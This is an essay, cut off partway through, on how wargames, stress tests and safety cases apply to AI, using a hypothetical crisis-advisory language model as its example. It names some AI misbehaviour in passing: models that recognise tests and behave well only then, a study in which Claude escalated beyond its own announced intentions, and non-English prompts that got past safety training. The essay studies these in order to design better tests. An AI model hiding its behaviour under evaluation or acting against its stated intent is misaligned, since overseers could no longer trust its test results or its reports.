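# Wargames and safety cases: what adversarial simulation can reveal and what it can certify

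## What wargames, stress tests and safety cases are for

A wargame is a simulated conflict or crisis in which players make decisions and an adjudicator or a set of rules determines the consequences. Armies have used wargames since the early nineteenth century to train officers and find flaws in their plans. A safety case lays out the reasoning and the evidence for believing that a system will be safe enough when people use it for one purpose in one setting. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants and offshore platforms must have one before they may run the installation. Both methods have recently been applied to artificial intelligence. Developers and governments now attack AI models in simulation, and someone then has to decide whether to deploy them. A simulation can show that a model fails, but the person who signs a safety case has to claim that it will fail rarely enough, which is much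 harder to support.

### The terms, with an instance of each

*The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) adopts the definition of a wargame written by Peter Perla, a longtime analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses. He defines it as a model or simulation of warfare, without real forces, in which the players' decisions shape events and events shape the players' next decisions. Rubel, who then chaired the wargaming department of the US Naval War College, excludes computer models that run by themselves, because nobody is making decisions, and panels of experts exchanging opinions. Researchers now also use the term when language models are the only players. The college's own Global War Game, held annually from 1979 to 2001, fits Perla's definition. In the 2000 game, a Blue team on the brink of war had to decide fast enough in the first exchanges to avoid catastrophic casualties. *Too Much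 Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025) describes the usual routine: each side plans and writes orders, and a team of experts then decides what happened, using the best data it has, its own judgement and sometimes dice.

A stress test puts a system under deliberately severe conditions to find where and how it fails. In 2011 the EBA, the European Union's banking authority, tested European banks against a hypothetical downturn in which GDP fell four percentage points below the baseline forecast. Supervisors wanted to know which banks would be in trouble if such a shock came, and which of them needed more capital beforehand.

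An adversarial simulation is any simulated test in which someone or something tries to make the system fail. Wargames and red-team exercises are both examples. In a red-team exercise, one group plays the attacker. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to the Prussian *Kriegsspiel* of 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and follows the practice through American Cold War simulations to the security testing of classified computer systems in the 1980s. In 2023, the hackers' conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest red-team exercise on AI. Majumdar and colleagues think the practice has narrowed, because earlier red teams also questioned the plan itself, while most AI red teams look for faults in a finished model.

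*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case for a large AI model open to anyone with a free online account. The objective is that the model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument is that the model is too weak to do such harm even if it tried, because it stays below a list of capability limits. The evidence consists of test results, expert consultations and a report from outside red-teamers. Readers of the case assume the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not vouch for its soundness, but it gives a fair idea of how adversarial simulation fits into a safety case. The red-teamers' report is one of several pieces of evidence, and since no red team could observe something that happens once in ten million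 years, the case has to rely mostly on the argument.

### Teaching, exploring, analysing

People run wargames to teach, to explore and to analyse, and a result good enough for one purpose may be useless for another.

A teaching game prepares its players by giving them practice in making decisions, and it can succeed even if the real war takes another course. Admiral Chester Nimitz, quoted by Compton and colleagues, said that officers at the Naval War College had played out the war with Japan so often, and in so many different ways, that nothing in it surprised them except the kamikaze attacks. That exception matters to anyone who tests AI systems, because years of games between able players missed a tactic that none of them had imagined.

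An exploratory game is a search for possibilities, such as weak points in a plan or reactions that no planner had considered. Umpires can run it loosely, which Rubel calls free assessment. They may even choose the situation the sponsor needs next and then work backwards to decide what must have caused it. A game run this way can still reveal real defects in a plan, but asking who won is meaningless.

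An analytic game is meant to compare or estimate something, such as whether one command arrangement works better than another. Rubel's rigid assessment suits this purpose better because fixed rules govern movement, detection and combat, so an analyst can trace an outcome back to its causes. The game also needs to be repeated. Rubel describes a student board game in which a small Red force scored a hit only on a one or a two on a ten-sided die. Red rolled a one or a two five times in a row, a probability of 0.2 to the fifth power, or about three in ten thousand, and wrecked a larger Blue fleet. Anyone who judged the two fleets by that play alone would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

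Wargamers do not claim to prove much. *Why Wargaming Works* (Perla and McGrady, 2011) presents wargaming as a tool for training, education and research. Rubel calls the knowledge it yields "indicative". A game can point to possibilities and to likely links between cause and effect in problems too ill-defined for calculation, but how far to rely on them is a matter of judgement. Compton and colleagues think that seeking quantitative rigour in a wargame misunderstands the method. Rubel, however, accepts that researchers have obtained valid statistical data by using simple games for repeated experiments on command and control. He objects to treating a single game as if it were a sample. This objection is much weaker when the subject is software, because a laboratory can put the same model through the same game several hundred times, provided that each run does not require a new team of officers.

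Wargames can also produce what Rubel calls "valid-looking garbage", and repeating a flawed game does not fix it. His example is the Global War Game of 2000, in which a small cell of experts played the national leadership and the game's directors pressed them for quick, aggressive decisions. This allowed the commanders below them to strike first and win an overwhelming victory. The conclusion afterwards was that fast, networked command was highly beneficial. Rubel thinks the unrealistic political layer made that conclusion invalid. A hundred replays with the same compliant leadership would have produced the same error and made the result look more precise.

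### One failure and many clean runs

Rubel treats two results as firm. In a homeland security game, a state emergency agency learned that federal disaster help would not arrive unless the state formally requested it. In a joint game of the US armed services, the players found that no service had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an early airborne assault. In the language of testing, these are existence claims, meaning claims that a failure can happen, and one reproducible example is enough to establish each. The example has to be reproducible because an umpire using the wrong table can also produce a failure.

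The staff adviser is a hypothetical language model that drafts and ranks response options for a crisis staff. People choose among the options, and the model cannot issue orders. If it ranks a needless escalation first in one game, and again when the testers replay that game, they know that this can happen.

Suppose instead that it plays fifty games without doing so. Testers call this a clean run, a set of trials (here, usually whole games) in which the failure they were looking for did not occur. A later game might still go wrong. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed around 1970 that software testing can show that bugs are present, but never that they are absent. This holds for any program with more possible inputs than anyone can try, and a language model that accepts free text is an extreme case.

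Dijkstra's remark means that tests cannot show a failure to be impossible, but people often wrongly take it to mean that clean tests tell us nothing about safety. Clean runs can support a bounding claim, which is that a failure happens no more often than a stated rate in a stated setting. If the staff adviser went wrong in one game out of a hundred, 300 independent games would all come out clean only about one time in twenty (0.99 to the power 300 is roughly 0.05), so 300 clean games are evidence that its failure rate is below one in a hundred.

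Wargames in which no failure is seen are evidence of safety only under conditions that the games do not establish by themselves. The trials must be independent of one another and resemble the crises the staff will face, the scorers must recognise a failure when it occurs, and the model must behave in the game as it would at work. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, takes the same view of red teams. It counts a failed attempt to break a safeguard in the safeguard's favour only alongside a separate argument that the search was reliable, for example because the attackers were capable and had good reason to try hard.

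The condition about behaviour at work has become harder to meet. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, count evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, among the tendencies that now make safety testing difficult in practice. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test can get through any number of games without a failure. These problems affect existence claims less, because a failure in an odd or unrepresentative game is still a failure, although somebody then has to argue that it matters outside the game.

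### Where the safety case comes from

Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport traditionally showed that a product was safe by following detailed design rules. According to Buhl and colleagues, a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach, because the rules did not push companies to examine the safety of a system as a whole. British nuclear licensing offered an alternative. Parliament introduced licences for nuclear sites in 1959, two years after a reactor fire at Windscale. Under the regime that developed from them, the operator must argue that its plant is safe, and the inspector examines that argument. After 167 people died on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended a similar duty for offshore operators.

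Writers on AI still borrow the Ministry of Defence's wording for safety cases. The ministry's Defence Standard 00-56, which AISI quotes, calls for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" for the system's safety in one stated use and one stated setting. A case for the staff adviser in a flood emergency would therefore not cover the same model in a naval confrontation, even if its software were unchanged.

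AI developers took up the idea of safety cases in 2024. AISI noted at the time that Anthropic had included "affirmative cases" in an outline of its rules for more capable models, and that one of Google DeepMind's levels of protection was a safety case validated by a red team. AISI also began drafting partial cases with companies and research groups. It called them sketches because it did not think anyone could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those available then.

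Some engineers outside AI also argue that safety cases give false assurance, because sound ones are very hard to write and reviewers struggle to catch weak ones. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, though most practitioners believe it does. Safety cases are accepted good practice, at least in Britain.

### The European nuclear stress tests

Nuclear plants in Europe already had licences and safety cases when an earthquake and tsunami caused severe accidents at the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant in Japan on 11 March 2011. Two weeks later, the EU's heads of government asked for "stress tests" of every nuclear plant in the Union. ENSREG, a European group of nuclear safety regulators, describes the process in its *Peer review report* (2012). Operators assessed their own plants by the end of October, and national regulators reviewed the assessments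 by the end of December. More than 70 reviewers from 24 countries then examined the national reports, sent over 2,000 written questions and visited all 17 participating countries.

They examined earthquakes, floods and extreme weather; the loss of electrical power or of the plant's means of removing heat; and the management of a severe accident. They assessed each plant on paper under conditions worse than it was designed for. For floods, ENSREG told operators to assume water levels further and further above the design level and to look for cliff edges, points at which slightly more water causes a sudden loss of safety. The French regulator, ASN (2011), had operators assume the loss of one line of defence after another, "irrespective of the probability of this loss".

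A stress test can assume that a flood has reached a nuclear plant, so it doesn't need an estimate of how likely the flood is. A licence does need one, because the plant's safety case rests on a design basis, the worst earthquake or flood that the plant must withstand, and engineers choose it by estimating how often such events occur. If the estimate is wrong, the plant can be in danger even when its safety case is in perfect order. At Fukushima, people had underestimated the tsunami hazard.

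| | Licence and safety case | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Up to the design basis; good practice is the event expected once in 10,000 years | Beyond the design basis, in steps, to find what gives way |
| Role of probability | Fixes the level that the plant must withstand | None; the assessor assumes the event or the loss |
| Result across Europe | No indication of a plant in breach of its licensing basis | Hundreds of technical upgrades, with practically every plant in need of some |
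| Legal force | The licence permits operation | None of its own; countries took part voluntarily, and national regulators impose any changes |

The European Commission's *Comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012) reports that national regulators found no technical reason to shut any plant, but it also lists weaknesses. Operators of four reactors would have less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power or the means of removing heat. Ten reactors had no seismic instruments on site. Many plants had yet to carry out measures agreed internationally after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The Commission put the cost of improvements at €10 billion to €25 billion for the EU's 132 operating reactors. These findings are consistent with the plants having met the standard set by their licences, because the stress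 tests examined how they would fare beyond it.

The exercise was weakest on the extreme events it was meant to explore. Nearly half the countries cited only generic safety margins for earthquakes beyond the design basis, and only a few raised the flood level step by step as ENSREG had specified. Many national reports argued instead that a larger flood was too improbable to consider, although the method was supposed to work without estimates of probability. The peer reviewers asked regulators to have the missing assessments done.

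WISE International, an anti-nuclear organisation, complained that the EU stress tests had no pass or fail criteria, citing *Critical Review of the EU Stress Test performed on Nuclear Power Plants*, which Wenisch and Becker (2012) wrote for Greenpeace. This is a fair description, since a list of weak points contains no threshold and nobody could honestly say that a plant had "passed". The regulators' view that every plant could keep running drew partly on their ordinary safety assessments, and a reader who doubted those assessments had little reason to change his mind.

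In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *European Council "Stress Tests" for UK nuclear power plants* (2011) reported no fundamental weakness in the design basis or the safety systems that the tests covered, but it made 19 findings. In one, the regulator told operators to review the margins of all their safety-significant equipment systematically and identify cliff edges, because they had so far concentrated on showing compliance and adding robustness. The regulator said it would regard the stress tests as over once the improved equipment and procedures were covered by the operators' normal process for changing and reviewing their safety cases under their licence conditions.

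## Stating what must be true before deployment

Before deploying the staff adviser, a ministry has to say how much risk is acceptable, as a regulator does when licensing a nuclear plant. The claim "The staff adviser is safe" doesn't specify a harm, a setting or a rate, so no number of wargames could confirm or refute it. A claim that evidence can support takes longer to write, and most of that work comes before anyone plays a game.

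### From the harm back to its causes

A harm is an injury or loss that somebody wants to prevent, and a hazard is a condition that can lead to it. Suppose the staff adviser helps a national crisis staff handle incidents at sea. The harm is a needless escalation, such as sending warships to confront what turns out to be a fishing fleet. The hazard is a harmful recommendation at the top of the list that the staff reads. This might happen if a mistranslated radio message makes an exercise look like preparation for an attack. The model then ranks a naval deployment first, a reviewer sees nothing wrong, the commander gives the order, and the other side sends ships of its own. At each step, testers can look for a failure and designers can add a safeguard.

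"Harmful" needs a definition that two scorers would apply in the same way. Scorers should call a recommendation harmful if experienced officers, given only what the staff knew at the time, would judge that it escalated the crisis needlessly. A recommendation's outcome is a poor guide to whether it was harmful, because sound advice sometimes ends badly. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell et al., 2024), a paper on AI systems that support military decisions, compares an enemy's next move to a coin toss, where thousands of tosses will show that the coin is fair without revealing how it will land next.

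Engineers have several ways of finding hazards nobody has thought of yet. To build a fault tree, they start from the harm and work back to the combinations of events that could produce it. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they take one component at a time and ask what happens if it fails. In a hazard and operability study, a team goes through a process step by step with prompts such as "none", "late" and "more". For the staff adviser, "none" raises the case where the model leaves waiting off its list of options. A scorer who looks only for reckless advice would pass that list, although the staff may escalate because they weren't offered the option of waiting.

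The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, requires hazard analysis for British defence projects that include AI. Project teams must report any new hazard to the people responsible for the safety of the whole system. They must also consider adversaries who feed the AI misleading inputs. For example, a rival navy that knew which reports the staff adviser reads could plant false information about a ship's position in one of them.

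### The setting in which the claim holds

The operating context is the users, tasks, inputs, connected tools and safeguards to which a safety claim applies. For the staff adviser, the users could be trained officers of one national staff, dealing with incidents at sea short of armed attack and using reports in English from listed sources. The model is not connected to any system that transmits orders, and a person reviews each recommendation. The claim covers one version of the model.

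Probasco and colleagues advise commanders to ask first how well a system's purpose is defined. A tool that calculates what ground a sniper can see from a given point has a narrow task, so its makers can test it thoroughly. Even a narrow tool can fail when its surroundings change. A model that learned to recognise flooded buildings from overhead images of Houston might not recognise them in Germany or Russia. Language models are harder to confine to a defined task. Vendors have shown them identifying enemy units, analysing intelligence, drafting courses of action and sending commands to a drone, all through one chat window. Probasco and colleagues expect operators to use such systems for tasks nobody has validated them for, partly because conversation makes the software seem like a human companion. For example, an officer who asks the staff adviser to translate an intercepted message is using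 it outside the operating context described above.

They next ask whether the training data supports the system's conclusions. Weather forecasters have vast numbers of measurements and well-understood physics, yet their forecasts are reliable for only about a week. Anyone predicting uprisings has a few hundred past cases at most. Simulated data helps where engineers understand the mechanism and can check it, as with missiles and ships, but much less where the outcome depends on social or political decisions. Naval crises are rare and political, so the staff adviser's operating context should exclude forecasts of what the other side will do. Probasco and colleagues suggest that it is safer for a system to report that unrest followed in 90 per cent of past cases with the same indicators than to announce a 90 per cent chance of an uprising.

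A system may still receive inputs from outside its stated operating context, which the ministry calls the operational design domain. JSP 936 therefore requires developers to demonstrate that the system behaves safely on those inputs. For example, the staff adviser might decline to rank any options and hand the question back to the staff. That behaviour then becomes part of the claim, and testers have to check it.

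### How often is too often

Someone must then decide how many harmful recommendations are tolerable, and it should not be the developer. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, take this principle from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of probabilistic risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should measure a risk and leave the decision to accept it to people who answer to the public. For a person's yearly chance of death from nuclear power, he recommended an upper bound of one in 10,000, about the level people accept in ordinary life, and a design target of one in 100 million.

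Starr also separated individual from societal risk. Individual risk now usually means one person's yearly chance of death, and societal risk means the probability of an event that kills many people. Sailors on patrol bear an individual risk from the staff adviser's mistakes. If a mistake led to a war, people in two countries would bear the consequences, and those in the rival country had no vote in choosing the government that accepted the risk. A single limit on "harmful recommendations" would not distinguish between these risks. The staff adviser's limit therefore applies to needless escalation short of opening fire, and any worse harm needs a separate, lower limit.

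British safety regulation adds a duty to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The operator must take each further precaution unless the money, time or trouble it requires would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

A fixed limit and ALARP can give opposite answers. Suppose the staff adviser meets its limit, and a second reviewer from another department would halve the number of harmful recommendations that get through but add ten minutes' delay. Under a fixed limit, the ministry may decline the extra reviewer. Under ALARP, it must add the reviewer unless it can show that the delay would do far more harm than the reviewer would prevent. Now suppose the staff adviser exceeds its limit and nobody can find another reasonably practicable precaution. The fixed limit would forbid deployment, but ALARP alone would allow it. The ministry can avoid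 both problems by requiring the adviser to meet the limit and then applying ALARP to the risk that remains. Wargames can supply evidence about whether the adviser meets the limit, but whether a precaution's benefits justify its drawbacks remains a matter of judgement.

### Existing thresholds and new systems

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots, should meet established risk thresholds before armed forces rely on them. In traditional engineering, a safety case shows that a system meets a limit that was set separately. They accuse AI companies of confusing setting a limit with showing that a system meets it, and cite Google DeepMind's use of a safety case to set a target. They also criticise promises that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", because nobody has defined or quantified the phrase. General tests of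 a model's abilities cannot replace specific requirements. Aviation regulators, for example, approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and do not certify vehicles in general.

Their example of an established scale is the safety integrity level, or SIL, which grades safety functions by how often they fail when needed. A SIL 1 function fails between one time in 100 and one time in 10, and a SIL 4 function fails between one time in 100,000 and one time in 10,000. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a substitute for such thresholds because AI systems fail differently and less predictably than people do.

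The best reply starts from what happens without the system. A fixed threshold counts the harm a system causes but not the harm it prevents. JSP 936 lets a project argue that its AI brings no greater risk than the technology or human judgement it replaces. For example, a route planner should fail no more often than the people who used to plan the routes. In the United States, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, signed a memo on counter-drone weapons on 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and officials may give interim approval when tests point to low or manageable risk. The risk of delay is easy to see when drones are already attacking a base. Anyone relying on the memo's exact wording should use the corrected copy from November, reported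 in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

A SIL describes how reliable a safety function must be once someone has set the tolerable risk, but there is no established figure for the tolerable risk of bad advice to a crisis staff. Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge that agreeing on such figures can take years or decades.

These replies justify a different standard, but a ministry still has to state one. To argue that the staff adviser is no riskier than an unaided staff, the ministry would need to know how often unaided staffs escalate needlessly, and few governments will have counted. Ten staffs using the same model may also all make the same mistake in the same week, whereas ten unaided staffs are likely to make different ones. A comparison with people may suit route planning, where the old failure rate is on record and the new failures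 resemble the old ones, but an absolute limit is easier to defend for the staff adviser.

### What British and American rules ask for

JSP 936 applies to any British defence project with AI in it. Its nearest American counterpart, the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers only weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reported in July 2026 that a presidential memorandum had given the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill in Congress that would write the directive's review process into law and add test criteria.

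| | Systems covered | Evidence required | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSP 936 | All UK defence projects that include AI | Hazard analysis; tests across the operating context, at its edges and beyond them; analysis of differences between the test environment and the real one; AI risks in the wider safety case | Version of November 2024 |
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Verification and realistic testing; senior review of autonomous weapons unless an exemption applies; scope for "appropriate levels of human judgment" | 2023 text; update ordered in 2026 |
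| Senate committee draft | Autonomous weapons and military AI | Reliable operation against adversaries who adapt; means of intervention and manual control; records of target selection; a central store of failures and near misses | Committee draft of June 2026, not law |

In its cover note to JSP 936, the ministry describes much of the document as an "ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools do not exist yet. It tells British teams that fall short to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance, but says projects must not adopt AI at all where the difficulty of assurance leaves too much risk. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates the safety of British military flying, warns that AI may bring risks that are hard to quantify in a system's safety case. It sees no general solution without safeguards in the surrounding design. A numerical limit on the whole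 arrangement of model, staff and procedures is therefore more useful than a limit on the model alone.

The American directive demands less human control than people often suppose. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the earlier version required a demanding senior review, with some exemptions, but neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition. In 2016 American diplomats said the vagueness was deliberate, since the right level depends on the circumstances.

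A US version of the staff adviser might fall outside the directive because the model only proposes options. Just Security considers it unclear where AI that drafts courses of action for commanders would fit. Buyers might not find much help in procurement guidance either. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), a study of the Pentagon's route for buying software, concludes that suitable controls often exist in principle, but the guidance that programme managers use does not consistently include them. Officials then have to know what to ask for or accept the contractor's approach. An American buyer would do well to write the harm, the operating context and the limit into the contract.

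### The staff adviser's two limits

The staff consults the adviser 2,000 times a year, and the responsible minister has decided that the staff may act on at most one harmful recommendation in ten years. That limits the model and its reviewers together to one such failure in 20,000 consultations.

This limit is an average. If harmful recommendations got through independently at exactly that rate, there would be two or more in about one decade in four. To be 95 per cent sure of no more than one in a decade, a minister would have to set the limit at about 1 in 56,000. "At most one in ten years" could mean either, so the claim should be worded to make clear which the minister meant.

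The limit for the model depends on how many harmful recommendations the reviewers catch. Let *p* be the share of consultations in which the model makes a harmful recommendation, and *m* the share of those recommendations that the reviewers miss. The staff then acts on a harmful recommendation in *p* × *m* of all consultations. If reviewers miss one in ten, *p* × 1/10 must not exceed 1/20,000, so *p* must not exceed 1/2,000. Over ten years, the model could make ten harmful recommendations, and the reviewers would stop nine of them.

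The full claim is now that when trained officers use this version of the staff adviser for incidents at sea short of armed attack, with the listed inputs and human review, they will act on a harmful recommendation in no more than 1 in 20,000 consultations on average. This claim rests on two supporting claims: the model makes a harmful recommendation in no more than 1 in 2,000 consultations, and reviewers miss no more than one in ten of these.

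Developers have good reason to want this allowance for human review, since it cuts the number of clean trials they need by a factor of ten. Reviewers need only be as reliable as the weakest device that still qualifies for SIL 1. But engineers can test such a device on the bench and expect it to behave much the same next year, while people are less consistent.

### When reviewers miss more than one in ten

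Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system over one's own judgement. Probasco and colleagues expect it to be especially troublesome where a system combines large amounts of data, because people assume that computers are better at this. Language models make this worse because they also supply reasons, and they can invent ones that fit what the user already expects. Experiments have found that such explanations make people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. A miss rate that testers measured on recommendations without explanations may therefore be too low for recommendations with persuasive ones.

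A good model also gives its reviewers little practice at catching harmful recommendations. If 1 in 2,000 recommendations is harmful, the whole staff would see about one a year. With six officers sharing the reviewing equally, each would see one roughly every six years, after some 2,000 harmless ones. Improving the model further could make the reviewers less attentive, so the ministry cannot assume that *m* will stay the same when *p* falls.

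The formula also requires *m* to be the miss rate for the model's own errors. A ministry might estimate it by planting mistakes written by testers and counting how many the reviewers catch. But the reviewers and the model may rely on the same faulty intelligence report, or make the same assumption about how a rival will react, and the reviewers will then approve the mistake because they would have made it themselves. Probasco and colleagues warn that a system's biases may grow stronger when they match those of its operators. Suppose a fifth of the model's harmful recommendations come from such shared errors, and reviewers miss nine in ten of these but only one in ten of the rest. The overall miss rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26 per cent.

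Time pressure can undo the allowance even when reviewers are capable and independent. Probasco and colleagues cite press reports that the Israeli military closely checked the output of its Lavender and Gospel targeting systems before October 2023, then stopped checking each target. In October 2026 Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that AI was pushing human judgement out of military operations as the pace increased, according to dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare*. If the staff adviser's reviewers had time to examine only half of its recommendations and approved the rest unexamined, they would miss 55 per cent of the harmful ones.

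| Quality of review (invented figures) | Harmful recommendations missed | Acted on in ten years, if the model errs once in 2,000 | Model limit needed to keep to one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 10% | 1 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Reviewers share a fifth of the model's errors | 26% | 2.6 | 1 in 5,200 |
| Reviewers often defer to the model | 30% | 3 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Reviewers examine only half the recommendations | 55% | 5.5 | 1 in 11,000 |
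| Reviewers approve everything | 100% | 10 | 1 in 20,000 |

A rule that somebody must review the output does not determine which row applies. The Pentagon has such a rule for software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since 8 September 2026 developers have had to treat AI-written code as unverified and get human approval for any change to safety-critical functions. The protection depends on how many faults the reviewers find. JSP 936 likewise recommends an extra check by a relevant expert when AI supports an important or risky decision, but that expert may share the staff's assumptions.

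Probasco and colleagues recommend that commanders train and formally qualify the operators, recertify each unit frequently, record incidents, and be ready to withdraw the system when conditions change. These measures would help keep the miss rate down, but the ministry would still need to measure it, using errors the model really makes and reviewers working at the pace of a crisis. Without that measurement, the ministry has no basis for the tenfold allowance and should hold the model itself to 1 in 20,000.

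## Designing a wargame that can expose failures

Now that the ministry has stated its claim about the staff adviser in words and numbers, testers can try to disprove it. Their chances depend on decisions they make before the first turn: which failure to look for, what crisis to stage, what the players want, which moves they may make, how freely the adversary may act, who decides the consequences, how many games to play and what to record. Each decision helps determine which failures the wargame can expose.

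### The failure to look for

The failures a wargame can expose depend on what its scorers have agreed to count. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models play eight nations in simulated crises, scored how far each nation escalated, and found that several models tended to escalate. Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use the design. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, adapted the code to look for attacks on civilians, which the law of armed conflict forbids.

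In each of Drinkall's games, one model played all six nations in a 14-turn air war. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 each played 30 games, ten set in each of the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. Drinkall counted strikes on civilian sites, such as hospitals, separately from strikes on dual-use sites, such as railway stations and power plants, which can be lawful targets. A score based only on a game's level of violence might have rated an attack on a refugee camp the same as an attack on an airbase.

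The ministry should likewise break "a harmful recommendation" down into specific failures that a scorer can recognise. For example, the staff adviser might rank a naval deployment above waiting because of one mistranslated message, omit waiting from its options, or treat a planted report as confirmed. Somebody should also read the transcripts for unlisted failures, or the testers will miss problems they did not anticipate, just as Nimitz did not anticipate kamikaze attacks.

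### The crisis and the clock

The staff adviser fails when it escalates a crisis needlessly, so testers have to stage crises in which restraint is the right answer. If the rival's ships are about to attack, almost any forceful advice will look sensible and the scorers will learn little. A more useful scenario has a fishing fleet that looks like a naval force on radar, an ambiguous radio message and one hour to respond.

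A wargame's time limit can matter as much as its scenario. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play one another as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair played six games and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals and a government fighting for survival. Nine games had only a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, at which the side holding more territory won.

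In a typical game without a deadline, GPT-5.2 went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, but in a typical game with one, it threatened a strategic nuclear strike. It would have looked cautious if tested only without a deadline. But Payne did not run the same crisis both with and without a deadline, and he acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story that came with it. In one deadline scenario, for example, players were told that the side that hesitated faced annihilation. Testers of the staff adviser can avoid this problem by playing each crisis twice and changing only the time allowed.

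The language of the prompts is also part of the scenario. Payne's games were all in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (August 2026) examines whether prompting a model in Japanese makes it more restrained because of the language's cultural associations. It also cites earlier work in which prompts in languages other than English got past a model's safety training, so changing the language could make behaviour better or worse. The staff adviser's operating context covers only reports in English. If officers will also paste in intercepted messages in other languages, the testers should too.

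### What the players want

Players pursue what the rules reward. In Payne's games, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory from its opponent in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Such rules are useful for finding out whether a model has any limit when escalation is rewarded, but they provide little evidence of how often it would escalate without that reward.

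*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which George Mason University's National Security Institute had an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT play Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. The institute's prompt told the model to weigh Russian priorities and the influence of Russian institutions, and to deduct points for escalation according to the risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home.

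The model kept up the pressure without starting an armed conflict. When Norway tried to board the platform, it sent armed coastguard vessels, banned exports of Arctic crude, protested to the UN Security Council, released staged footage and began covert underwater work. This split the attachés between those who wanted to keep pushing and those who feared losing the public argument. The model never made a nuclear threat. Experts on Russia who reviewed the game found the model's behaviour coherent but more measured than the Kremlin's, with none of the sudden, disproportionate moves they would expect. Wolfe attributes this partly to the penalty for escalation and partly to language models' tendency towards reasoned consensus.

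A NATO team could use this game to find weaknesses in how it handles ambiguous pressure, but it would learn nothing about how it handles a reckless opponent, because the prompt penalized recklessness. The contrast with Payne's games is striking, but the models, crises and opponents all differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the scoring.

The staff adviser should play some games under the instructions that the ministry intends to use and others under instructions that favour a particular kind of advice. An adviser that gives balanced advice under a neutral brief may stop doing so when a minister who wants to look strong before an election asks for "firm options".

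### The moves on offer

Payne's players chose from a ladder of 30 actions, which he adapted from the 44 rungs of the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. They saw only descriptions in words. For the analysis, Payne gave each action a number:

| Value | Actions |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return to positions held before the crisis |
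| 3 to 100 | Eleven steps from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear signals, deployments, demonstrations and threats |
| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes, from one tactical strike to a campaign |
| 850 and 950 | Threats of strategic nuclear attack |
| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres |

With a fixed ladder, scorers don't have to argue about what a player did. Payne also had each player announce an intention and then choose an action, which could differ from the announcement. This revealed a failure that a record of actions alone would have missed. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. It went further than announced in 70 per cent of its moves in the middle of the ladder and 60 per cent near the top.

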